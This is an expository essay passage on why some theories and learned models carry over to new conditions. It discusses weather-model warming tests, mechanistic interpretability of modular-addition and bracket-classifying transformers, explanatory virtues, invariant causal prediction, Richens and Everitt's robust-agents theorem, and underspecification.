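NeuralGCM's global figures were roughly right, though the air warmed too little at +4°C. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak warming to the model's lack of feedbacks from the land, but this alone does not explain why the response per degree fell between +2°C and +4°C. The winds were less accurate than the global figures, with the southern jet stream moving towards the equator instead of towards the pole as it did in the physics-based models.

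NeuralGCM also produced too much cooling high in the atmosphere over the tropics. In recent decades the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and damage to the ozone layer. NeuralGCM has neither as an input. Chen and colleagues think it learned that the two trends go together, so when they warmed the sea and changed nothing else, it cooled the stratosphere too, as if the warmer sea caused the cooling.

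Nobody has observed the atmosphere above seas 4°C warmer than today's, so this test can only compare results with those of other models. The cloud formulas in those models also contain numbers that modellers tuned to the present climate, and agreement among the models is weaker evidence than a measurement.

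## Explanations of trained neural networks, tested on new inputs

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can run it on any input and alter any part of it, whereas nobody can warm the real sea by 4°C to check a weather model. Researchers use this access to work out how networks produce their answers. Their explanations are theories, and like theories about planets or cells, they can fit the cases they were based on but fail on others. Since 2023, researchers have revised the accepted explanation even for networks that do a simple kind of addition.

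### What an interpretation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the calculations inside a network produce its outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers know every number in a network and can compute its output for any input, yet usually can't say why it gives those outputs. An interpretation describes the calculation in terms that people can follow.

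Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an interpretation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the numbers the network computes. The second kind of match is much stronger, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every answer without sharing a step. But they define even this stronger match over a chosen range of inputs, so an interpretation can get every step right within that range and be wrong outside it.

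*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the model writes the masculine "el". The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Both readings fit all the training data and would fit more data of the same kind, but a sentence about a male nurse could show which is right. The difference matters because only the first reading means that the model infers gender from profession.

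Lee and colleagues cite an example from a real language model. Using text in a chat format, researchers found a pattern of activity that they linked to the model's refusals, but the pattern did not carry over to ordinary web text. *Position* (2026) therefore recommends testing interpretations under distribution shifts that leave the proposed mechanism working but break the shortcuts that could imitate it.

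### Addition on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. This is modular addition, with a modulus of 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do it with a modulus of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on most others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

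Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network was using trigonometry. On the 12-hour clock, the method works like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees an hour. 8 becomes 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866. 6 becomes 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

 cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5

 sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.866

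3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the combined angle, which is 60°. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers around one circle, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network mainly used five circles, on which successive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart. If we add up the five scores with equal weights, the right answer gets 5 and its neighbours get about −2.

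Removing the five circles from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

### The pizza algorithm

Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks add differently. Step 2 above multiplies numbers that depend on both inputs, which a transformer can do with its attention, the part that sets how much weight each input gets. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with constant attention weights, both with a modulus of 59, and both got every answer right.

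Zhong and colleagues concluded that the second network averages the two points instead of adding the angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 on the clock lies in the direction of 7, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. They called this the pizza algorithm because the midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices.

The method has a weakness. The midpoint between 8 and 2 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 9 and 3, although the sums are different. The score for an answer at angle C is

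|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

so it shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The clock algorithm's score is only the second factor. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. With one circle the network was right 33% of the time and with three 91%, so the circles cover for one another's weak spots.

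Someone who had carefully checked that one network used the clock algorithm could therefore have wrongly assumed that a very similar network used it too, and comparing the two networks' answers would not have revealed the mistake.

The contrast between the two algorithms has since come into doubt as well. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both networks carry out one general method, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. Several whole numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but the theorem guarantees that only one, 10, does both. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows down the answer. On this account, the number of circles a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. Counts from networks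 with many different moduli closely fitted a logarithmic curve, which is a harder test than explaining one network.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. A clock should place the combined inputs on the rim of a circle, while averaging should spread them over a disc. Both networks produced a disc. After studying hundreds more circuits, they concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But Zhong and colleagues had measured a real difference in how much the two networks' scores depend on the distance between the inputs. Whether that makes them different algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. All the accounts agree that the networks represent the individual inputs as points on circles.

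### Two rules for brackets

Modular addition has a small, fixed set of inputs, so it can't show whether an interpretation holds for unfamiliar kinds of input. To test this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

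| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Training |
| ((() | False | False | Training |
|)( | True | False | Only the new test |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in their training settings and random starting points. All were at least 99% accurate on held-out strings of the familiar kind. On 1,000 strings of the new kind, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted the strings that began with an opening bracket, a rule that would have failed on the training data. The rest gave mixed answers.

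Li and colleagues then tried to forecast each network's choice without using the new strings. They examined the transformer's attention heads, components that each have their own attention weights. They looked for heads whose attention distinguished positions where the string so far has more closing brackets than opening ones from positions where it doesn't. A head counted if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The method missed 32% of the networks that mostly followed the rule.

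They compared this forecast with a baseline that used only the training settings. The scores below are AUCs for telling nesting networks from the rest, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecast based on | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

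The baseline, which did not use the networks' internals, was the most accurate on an ordinary held-out test. When the networks came from a combination of depth and regularisation that was new to the forecaster, the baseline fell almost to chance, while the two methods that used attention kept some of their accuracy. This is good evidence that the attention heads carry information of their own, though Li and colleagues could score only six such combinations.

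### Patterns the network does not need

Li and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes, to test whether the heads carry out the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks whose heads had picked out the offending positions in the new strings became worse at applying the rule, as expected, but networks whose heads had attended to the other positions became better at it. The heads in this second group had been interfering with the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would apply it.

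Li and colleagues found this reversal when they classified heads by their attention on the new strings, but a head's type can change from one kind of string to the other. A quarter of the heads that were of the obstructive type on familiar strings switched to picking out the offending positions in the new ones. When the researchers classified heads by their attention on the familiar strings, as a forecast would require, ablating heads of either type tended to weaken the nesting rule.

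Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that follows the grammar produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". The two rules gave the same questions throughout the training data. Among the models with an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, 76% followed the grammatical rule, but disabling these heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

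The forecast was modest, since the published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models followed the grammatical rule. Still, a head that a model doesn't need can predict what the model will do, because the same training can produce both the head and the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that some heads in the bracket networks are side effects of learning how brackets nest.

### A helix in a network that predicts nuclear masses

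Physicists need the masses of very unstable nuclei, which are hard to measure, so a network that predicts masses is useful mainly outside its data. Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2025), in *The DNA of nuclear models*, interpreted such a network. It predicts a nucleus's binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart, from its number of protons Z and neutrons N. A formula from the 1930s, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid, starts with the terms

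binding energy ≈ a(Z + N) − b(N − Z)²/(Z + N)

and adds others for the surface, the repulsion between protons and the pairing of particles.

The network represents each value of Z and each value of N by 1,024 initially random numbers. After training, these values formed a double helix when plotted along the three most important directions, with one strand for protons and one for neutrons. The distance along the axis grows in proportion to Z or N, so adding the two distances gives Z + N. The angle between two points on the strands gives N − Z. The numerator of the second term depends only on this difference, so the network can reuse the same circle along the whole axis. Richardson and colleagues note that the network could combine the angles without multiplying, following the derivation Zhong and colleagues gave for the pizza algorithm.

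To check that the network uses the helix, researchers altered the helix and left the rest of the network unchanged. Stretching the helix along its axis changed the first term in proportion, and widening it changed the second term. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes similar tests on a network trained on the output of a mass formula.

The liquid-drop formula has a typical error of about 3,000 keV, compared with 130 keV for a fuller version of the network, so the helix explains the part physicists already knew. The extra accuracy came mostly from small corrections, each roughly the sum of a number that depends on Z and one that depends on N. Robert Jaffe had noticed this pattern as an undergraduate, and it appeared in a 1969 paper that physicists had largely forgotten. The pattern arises because the energy levels of single protons and neutrons change little between nearby nuclei.

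The pattern implies something we can check without the network. Suppose we correct a standard physics model's prediction for one nucleus using the model's errors on the nuclei around it. Neighbours with the same Z or the same N should help more than neighbours that differ in both, even closer ones.

| Neighbours used for the correction | Typical error (keV) |
|---|---|
| None | 279 |
| Same Z or N, one step away | 175 |
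| Same Z or N, two steps away | 186 |
| Different Z and N, one step away in each | 277 |

A more careful version of the correction reduced the error to 115 keV. Its performance near the edge of the measured nuclei gives some idea of how far to trust it:

| Measured neighbours, out of 24 | Error without correction (keV) | Error with correction (keV) |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 268 | 94 |
| 11–19 | 300 | 160 |
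| 1–10 | 391 | 207 |

The correction still removes almost half the error where few neighbours have known masses. But every nucleus in the table has at least one measured neighbour, so these figures do not test predictions far from the data. They also support the correction more than the network. Physicists know why the correction works and where to expect trouble, such as near lead-208, where the simple sum breaks down. The network comes with no such explanation. If a value of N never appeared in training, the 1,024 numbers that represent it would never have been adjusted to fit a measured mass. The network would not extend the helix to that value, although a physicist could do so by hand.

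### Proposed standards

Researchers have also produced two incompatible interpretations of the same network, one trained to combine permutations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs agreed reasons for preferring one interpretation to another. They draw on philosophy of science for a list of explanatory virtues. Accuracy is success on the data that went into the interpretation, and fruitfulness is success on later data. Other virtues include simplicity, unification (connecting separate observations) and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers

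log(accuracy) − complexity

This has the same form as Akaike's score for curves, and it penalises interpretations that researchers can keep patching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a risk of such patching with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers can improve the match to the network's activity by enlarging the dictionary, even if some entries hardly affect the network's output.

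Their definition of fruitfulness covers both new data from the same source and data from a distribution shift. These need separate scores because, for the bracket networks, the forecast based on training settings was the best on one kind of data and nearly useless on the other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are promising. This method uses an interpretation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and a better interpretation gives a shorter proof or a higher bound. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models, and the guarantee applies only to the stated range of inputs.

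Lee and colleagues argue that interpretations should be falsifiable, so that engineers can rely on them to repair a model; reproducible, so that a faulty mechanism found behind a correct answer isn't just noise; and predictive, so that they reveal failures before anyone has seen them. They judged four families of methods and found that none clearly met all three criteria. These ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Lee and colleagues gave attention patterns a failing mark for prediction, although such patterns did predict the behaviour of the bracket networks.

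Tests of prediction also need a baseline. *Pando* (2026) scores interpretability methods by how much better they forecast a model's behaviour than methods that only question the model. Without that comparison, an interpretability method could get credit for forecasts that could have been made from the model's answers alone.

### Whether prediction is enough

Li and colleagues argue that an interpretation can succeed by predicting behaviour, whether or not it identifies the mechanism. In philosophy this is instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting what we can observe. Their results give this view some support. Disabling attention in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and the effects on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on new ones. A researcher who ran the causal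 test only on familiar strings could have dismissed parts of the network that matter on new strings.

The main reply is that people want to change models as well as forecast them. An engineer who wanted a bracket network to stop using the nesting rule might remove the attention heads that correlate with nesting, but in some networks this would strengthen the rule. The engineer could not predict that from the correlation alone. On Woodward's account, a forecast based on correlation also doesn't explain the network's behaviour.

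Such forecasts also depend on having many comparable networks whose behaviour is already known, which a company with one very large model does not have. The bracket forecasts became less accurate as soon as the training settings were unfamiliar.

Researchers don't need to predict a model's answer to a new input when they can run the model on it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this point about its own test, in which explanations of a language model's behaviour have to predict how its answer would change if the prompt changed. The test is practice for questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model has privately recognised that it is being evaluated. On those questions, researchers can judge a method that only predicts by its record elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such predictions to those of an oracle, which we can believe only because it has been right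 before. Researchers can test a causal account further, because it also implies what should happen when they alter the mechanism, on both new and familiar inputs.

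## Why some theories carry over to new conditions

Each of the eight cases includes a model that held under some changes in conditions and failed under others. The table lists one such model, or a family of similar models, from each case, along with the hardest test it passed and a test it failed.

| Model | What went into it | Hardest test it passed | Test it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law of gravitation | Orbits of the known planets | Locating an unseen planet, Neptune, to within about a degree | The slow turning of Mercury's orbit |
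| The double helix | X-ray photographs and known chemistry | The number of links between the strands of circular DNA | The direction of the twist, which is leftward in some sequences |
| Mendeleev's periodic table | Weights and properties of about 60 elements | The atomic weights and volumes of three undiscovered elements | Elements lighter than hydrogen |
| The Phillips curve | British wages and unemployment, 1861–1913 | British wages after the Second World War | Inflation in the 1970s |
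| A transformer trained on orbits | 10 million simulated solar systems | New systems from the same simulator | The force on each planet |
| CellGemma | 564 million cell profiles and experiments with 15,905 perturbations | Picking untried compounds that raised a marker on cancer cells | One of three cancer cell lines, where the compounds added almost no benefit |
| Learned weather models | About 40 years of past weather | Realistic responses to disturbances unlike any real day | Category 5 storms, when the training data had no strong ones |
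| The "clock" explanation of networks that add | One small transformer | Disabling the five circles it relies on, which cut accuracy to chance | Similar networks, which seem to combine their inputs differently |

An explanatory theory can fail under new conditions, and a predictive fit can hold. Newton's law of gravitation is an explanatory theory, but it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. Mendeleev's table was closer to a predictive fit, and it correctly described elements nobody had seen. Eight well-known cases are too few to show how often either kind of model succeeds, but a good account of why theories carry over should at least explain where each of these models stopped working.

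Neither simplicity nor a record of successful predictions guarantees that a theory will hold under new conditions. The Phillips curve has only three fitted numbers, but it broke down in the 1970s. Mendeleev had correctly predicted gallium, scandium and germanium before he predicted newtonium, an element that does not exist.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to account for. His standard example is the seasons. In Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone must spend part of each year in the underworld, and her mother Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, is too sad to let anything grow. The myth is testable, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and news that Australia has summer during the Greek winter would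 have refuted it. But a believer could have replied that Demeter drives the warmth from her own hemisphere into the other. Almost any other part of the story can change too, since a different god with a different grievance would account for the same winters.

The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half of the year. If both hemispheres had summer in the same months, changing the angle would not make this explanation fit. The same angle also determines how high the sun stands at noon and how long the days are at every latitude. A theory like this has definite implications for places nobody considered when developing it, because it has no parts that could be changed to suit each one.

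The double helix fits this idea well. In 1976 Rodley's group replaced the coil with strands lying side by side and still matched all the evidence they considered, so the coil was easy to vary. The base pairing was hard to vary, and it is the part that has held in every form of DNA found since. Newton's law of gravity is also hard to vary. Changing its exponent even slightly, to account for Mercury's orbit, gave the wrong motion for the moon.

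Being hard to vary does not make a theory true, since Newton's law was hard to vary and still slightly wrong. It is also difficult to judge in advance whether a theory is hard to vary. Changing any of the three numbers in the Phillips curve spoils its fit to the years before 1914, but adding a term for expected inflation, of almost any size, would have left the fit nearly unchanged, because expected inflation hardly moved in those years. The curve was therefore easy to vary, but in a way few people thought of trying until the 1960s. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score for explanations of networks has the same weakness, since somebody has to choose which edits to try.

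### Unification

The philosopher Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. Chemists once had separate laws for how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume and how fast gases diffuse. The theory that gases consist of moving molecules explains both.

Facts proved hard to count, because we can split any law into two or join it to another. In 1981 Philip Kitcher suggested counting patterns of argument instead, which are templates with blanks to fill in. In Newton's mechanics, we list the bodies and the forces on them, put these into "force equals mass times acceleration", and solve for the motion. The same template works for planets, pendulums and tides. On Kitcher's account, the best explanations belong to the system that derives the most conclusions from the fewest templates.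 The templates must also be stringent, which means they restrict what can go into the blanks. Without this requirement, the single template "God wanted it, and whatever God wants happens" would count as an explanation of everything.

Kitcher used this to deal with the flagpole problem without mentioning causes. We can derive the height of any object from how someone made it or how it grew, whether or not it casts a shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would add a template without adding conclusions, so it is not part of the best system. But Newton's laws also work backwards. An astronomer can use the template for forecasting the planets' positions to calculate where they were a year ago from where they are tonight, even though their present positions do not explain their past ones.

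Several recent writers on AI appeal to unification. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that Newton's great advance over epicycles was compression, because one law covered orbits, falling apples and tides. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe explanation as finding a few reusable mechanisms that account for many observations.

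A theory that covers varied phenomena has already held under many different conditions, which is some reason to expect it to hold under new ones. But its breadth does not show which conditions it will fail under. Mendeleev's table covered more than 60 elements and the Phillips curve covered almost a century of data, yet the double helix, which describes a single kind of molecule, has carried over to new conditions better than either.

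### Predictions that stay the same across environments

Woodward's notion of invariance specifies the changes under which a relationship still holds. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this notion into a statistical method. A model that predicts a quantity from all of its direct causes should work equally well in every environment, as long as nothing has interfered with the quantity itself. A model that uses other variables may work less well in some environments than in others.

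Here is a small invented example. Gene A's activity affects gene B's, and gene B's affects gene C's. Measured as departures from the average,

B = A + random error

C = B + random error

A researcher who does not know this wants to predict B. In untreated cells, A and both errors have a variance of 1. The researcher also has cells treated with a drug that makes A vary more (variance 8) and disturbs C (error variance 9) but does not act on B directly. With plenty of data, the best linear predictions are:

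| B predicted from | Weights, untreated | Average squared error, untreated | Weights, treated | Average squared error, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2 | None | 9 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| A and C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 |

Only the model that uses A alone has the same weight and the same error in both environments, so the method identifies A as a cause of B. In untreated cells this model is less accurate than the one that uses A and C, so a researcher who chose between them by a held-out test there would reject it. But when the model with A and C keeps its untreated-cell weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and is applied to treated cells, its error rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while the error of the model with A alone stays at 1.

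The method tries every set of predictors and keeps those whose relationship to the outcome passes a statistical test for being the same in all environments. It identifies a variable as a cause only if that variable is in every set it keeps. Peters and colleagues proved that if each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a set, the chance of identifying any false cause is at most 5%. This is because the true set of causes is kept at least 95% of the time, and when it is, no variable outside it can be in every kept set.

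The method often identifies no causes. With only one environment, it cannot identify any, because every set of predictors passes the test, including the empty one. It also identifies none if the drug disturbs only C, because B then varies just as much in both kinds of cell. Its two main assumptions are that the environments do not interfere with B directly and that no hidden variable affects both B and its predictors.

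Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, using data on the activity of 6,170 genes. They treated 160 ordinary samples as one environment and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene as another, leaving out the strains needed to check each prediction. The method made eight testable predictions that deleting one gene would change the activity of another, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and picking the eight most strongly correlated pairs gave one or two correct predictions. With a looser setting, 9 of 21 were correct. The method did clearly better than chance, though eight predictions are very few for so many genes and the result depends on the settings. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that researchers usually cannot check a causal claim with the data they already have, but the strains with deleted genes made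 it possible here.

Invariance explains the failures in the table better than the other accounts do. It also explains why a predictive fit can hold under new conditions without an explanatory theory. Mendeleev's periodic table, for example, worked wherever atomic weight increased with atomic number.

However, a relationship that has been invariant so far may still change. Phillips's curve might well have passed a test across the periods he studied, because expected inflation hardly varied between them. Invariance is strong evidence only if the environments tested differ in the respects that will matter later.

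### Richens and Everitt's theorem

Anyone who has a causal model of a system can use it to choose well after the system changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a converse. They showed that an agent that chooses well after a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. They measure how well an agent chooses by its regret, which is how far its average result falls short of the best possible. The theorem has these assumptions:

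1. The agent's decision does not affect the part of the world that determines how good the decision was. Forecasts and diagnoses usually meet this condition, while steering a car does not.
2. No single decision is best however the world behaves.
3. The agent has low regret after every "local" intervention on any of the variables, and after random mixtures of these. A local intervention fixes a variable, or shifts its values by a rule that ignores the other variables.
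4. The agent knows which intervention has taken place.

The theorem also excludes some finely balanced worlds, such as one where a cause changes how much the outcome varies but not its average.

The proof is a procedure for working out the causal model from the agent's decisions. We can illustrate it with the barometer. A ship's captain decides each day whether to sail or stay in port. The right choice is to stay if a storm comes and to sail otherwise, so a perfect captain stays when the chance of a storm is above one half. The captain cannot see the sky or the instruments but knows which interventions we make.

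Suppose that we set the air pressure low on a random share q of days and somehow prevent storms on all the others. The chance of a storm is then q × P(storm | do(pressure low)). As we raise q from zero, the captain sails until q reaches 0.667 and then stays in port. The chance of a storm must be one half at that point, so P(storm | do(pressure low)) is 0.5/0.667, or 0.75. Where storms are rarer than one day in two, we cause a storm on the other days instead:

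| Set on a share q of days | On the other days | Captain's choice changes at q = | Chance of a storm this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | No storm | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Pressure high | Storm | 0.526 | 0.05 |
| Needle low | Storm | 0.617 | 0.19 |
| Needle high | Storm | 0.617 | 0.19 |

We can tell from these four numbers, without looking at the weather, that the pressure affects storms and the needle does not. A captain who trusted the needle would make mistakes in the last two rows. Richens and Everitt apply the same step to one variable after another, starting with the direct causes of the result and working back to the causes of those causes. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, by an amount that grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links can go undetected.

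The theorem is about what an observer could work out from an agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that the agent contains a separate model that it consults. A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, compares this to the well-known result that a gambler whose bets are consistent enough can be described as maximising a utility function, even if the gambler never calculates one. The observer also chooses the variables in the recovered model. Another objection in the post is that real agents have to notice changes for themselves. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder, so any agent that can do it must have learned a causal model too.

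The theorem also does not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from those data, and none can adapt to every change. The theorem covers only agents that can adapt to a very demanding range of changes. Even the orbit network in which Liu and colleagues found Newton's force would give the wrong answer for a heavier star, so the theorem does not apply to it.

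Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that pursue goals requiring several steps. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well only on average, and also covers agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. When an agent sees everything, its choices reveal roughly what each action would do. They do not in general settle counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened this time if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations when its goals never require it to tell them apart. The Othello networks that confused boards with the same legal moves are a likely example.

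### Equal scores, different models

Most machine learning researchers choose between models by their accuracy on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on such data. Similarly, a set of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. Nearly all of the 270 bracket networks, for example, were right on familiar strings, but they disagreed about strings that start with a closing bracket.

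D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a mole they think is cancerous, and one network for diagnosing moles had learned to rely on the ink. The ink improves predictions on the photographs used for training and testing, so every accurate network trained on them should learn to use it, and all should fail in the same way on unmarked skin. When a procedure is underspecified, at least one of the equally accurate models may be right for the new conditions, but accuracy on held-out data does not show which.

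To detect the problem, they train the same network several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random starting point, and compare the copies on "stress tests". They describe three kinds. One compares accuracy between groups, such as patients with different skin types. Another uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as photographs from a different camera. The third changes a single input and checks whether the answer changes as it should. They found signs of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, including differences between copies that started from different random numbers.

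*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that more data collected without intervening cannot always show what an intervention would do. Suppose two models fit everything anyone could observe without intervening, but predict different results for 40% of possible interventions. Any prediction a learner makes for one of those interventions is wrong under at least one of the models, so its error rates under the two models add up to at least 40%. The learner must therefore be wrong about at least 20% of interventions under one of them, however much of this data it has.

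They demonstrated this with images of three handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based answers 26% of the time, as often as hue-based answers would.

More accurate models may disagree less. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that medical models that are equally good overall can give the same patient conflicting predictions, but that larger models conflict less when the extra size improves accuracy. Having several models vote, and giving no answer when they disagree, also helps. These findings are compatible with the result from Khanzadeh and colleagues, which concerns cases that ordinary data never contain. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes the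 opposite situation in financial data, which contain so little information that many different models fit them almost equally well.

### The case for prediction first

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that researchers should put prediction first. He complained that most statisticians assumed a simple model of how nature produces the data, fitted it, and drew conclusions about nature from the fitted numbers. If the model represents nature poorly, those conclusions are about the model, not nature. Breiman preferred to treat nature's mechanism as unknown and use whatever method predicts best on held-out data. In one of his examples, the standard model wrongly predicted whether a patient would live or die for about 17% of hepatitis patients, compared with about 12% for a "random forest" of many decision trees. The two methods also disagreed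 about which medical measurements mattered most, and Breiman trusted the random forest because it was more accurate.

This argument is serious because economists built their models of households and firms to be explanatory, yet most of the estimated parameters drifted over time. Breiman also knew that very different models can have the same error, which he called the Rashomon effect. But his remedy, testing accuracy on held-out data, gives no basis for choosing between equally accurate models.

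In 2008, the journalist Chris Anderson went further, writing in *Wired* that large data sets would bring the "end of theory". Gross, in *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, replies that biologists do not have to choose between data and theory. In Gross's main example, researchers studied microRNAs, short molecules that reduce gene activity by binding to messenger RNA. Machine learning was central to their model, but they combined it with other methods, and Gross argues that the result helped explain how microRNAs work.

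The most persuasive version of the prediction-first view today is that, with broad enough training data, few conditions are new to a model. The weather networks forecast strong Atlantic storms much better when their training data included strong storms from other oceans, so they did not have to extrapolate as far as it first appeared. Illumina won the 2026 cell competition with experiments on more than 200 cell lines. Engineers can often collect more data sooner than scientists can find a mechanism. The Transmitter adds that the public pays for science mainly because of its results, so most people would accept a seizure treatment that works even if nobody understands it.

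Khanzadeh and colleagues' analysis helps show the limits of this argument. It separates combinations of circumstances that happen to be missing from a sample from those that never arise without an intervention. Collecting more data eventually supplies the first kind but never the second. Broader data help most when they come from experiments or from places that really differ. They help little with a policy no government has tried or a sea 4°C warmer than today's. There is also no reliable warning when a network is used outside the conditions it was trained on. Weather networks trained without strong storms, for example, forecast weak ones instead, with no indication that the forecasts were wrong. Putting prediction first is therefore a good policy when a model will be used within tested conditions, but a risky one when the model is meant to help someone change those conditions.

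Posner and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers should design networks around reusable mechanisms from the start, because they cannot reliably find mechanisms in a network trained only to predict. The orbit transformer supports this conclusion. But Liu and colleagues recovered the force after fairly small changes to how a network processed positions and past motion, so a redesign may not always be necessary.

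### Networks in place of theories, and theories from AI systems

People often use a network in place of a theory. For example, when a simulation is too slow, physicists train a network to imitate it. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) think an opaque network is acceptable here if it reproduces the simulation accurately and its users know the range in which it works. The simulation already provides the explanation. They hold that learned models differ from traditional ones only in size, so both face the same scientific questions. But they also hold that a genuine discovery must be something people can understand and relate to existing knowledge.

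A network can also contain part of an explanation. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues discuss networks that predict how neurons in the brain respond to images. They argue that the title question is badly posed because the answer depends on what counts as an explanation and which feature of vision someone wants to explain. The order of a network's layers might match the stages of processing in the brain even if its learning process is nothing like that of animals.

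When an AI system writes down a theory, other people can test it themselves. In Yang and colleagues' simulated room, GPT-6 Astra reported that two balls swap colours when they collide, and supported this with a collision between two red balls. Other people can test that law on balls and colours the system never tried, without knowing how its network works. If the law passes these tests, they can use it without the network. By contrast, the only way to find out what the orbit transformer would predict in a new situation is to run its 109-million-parameter network.

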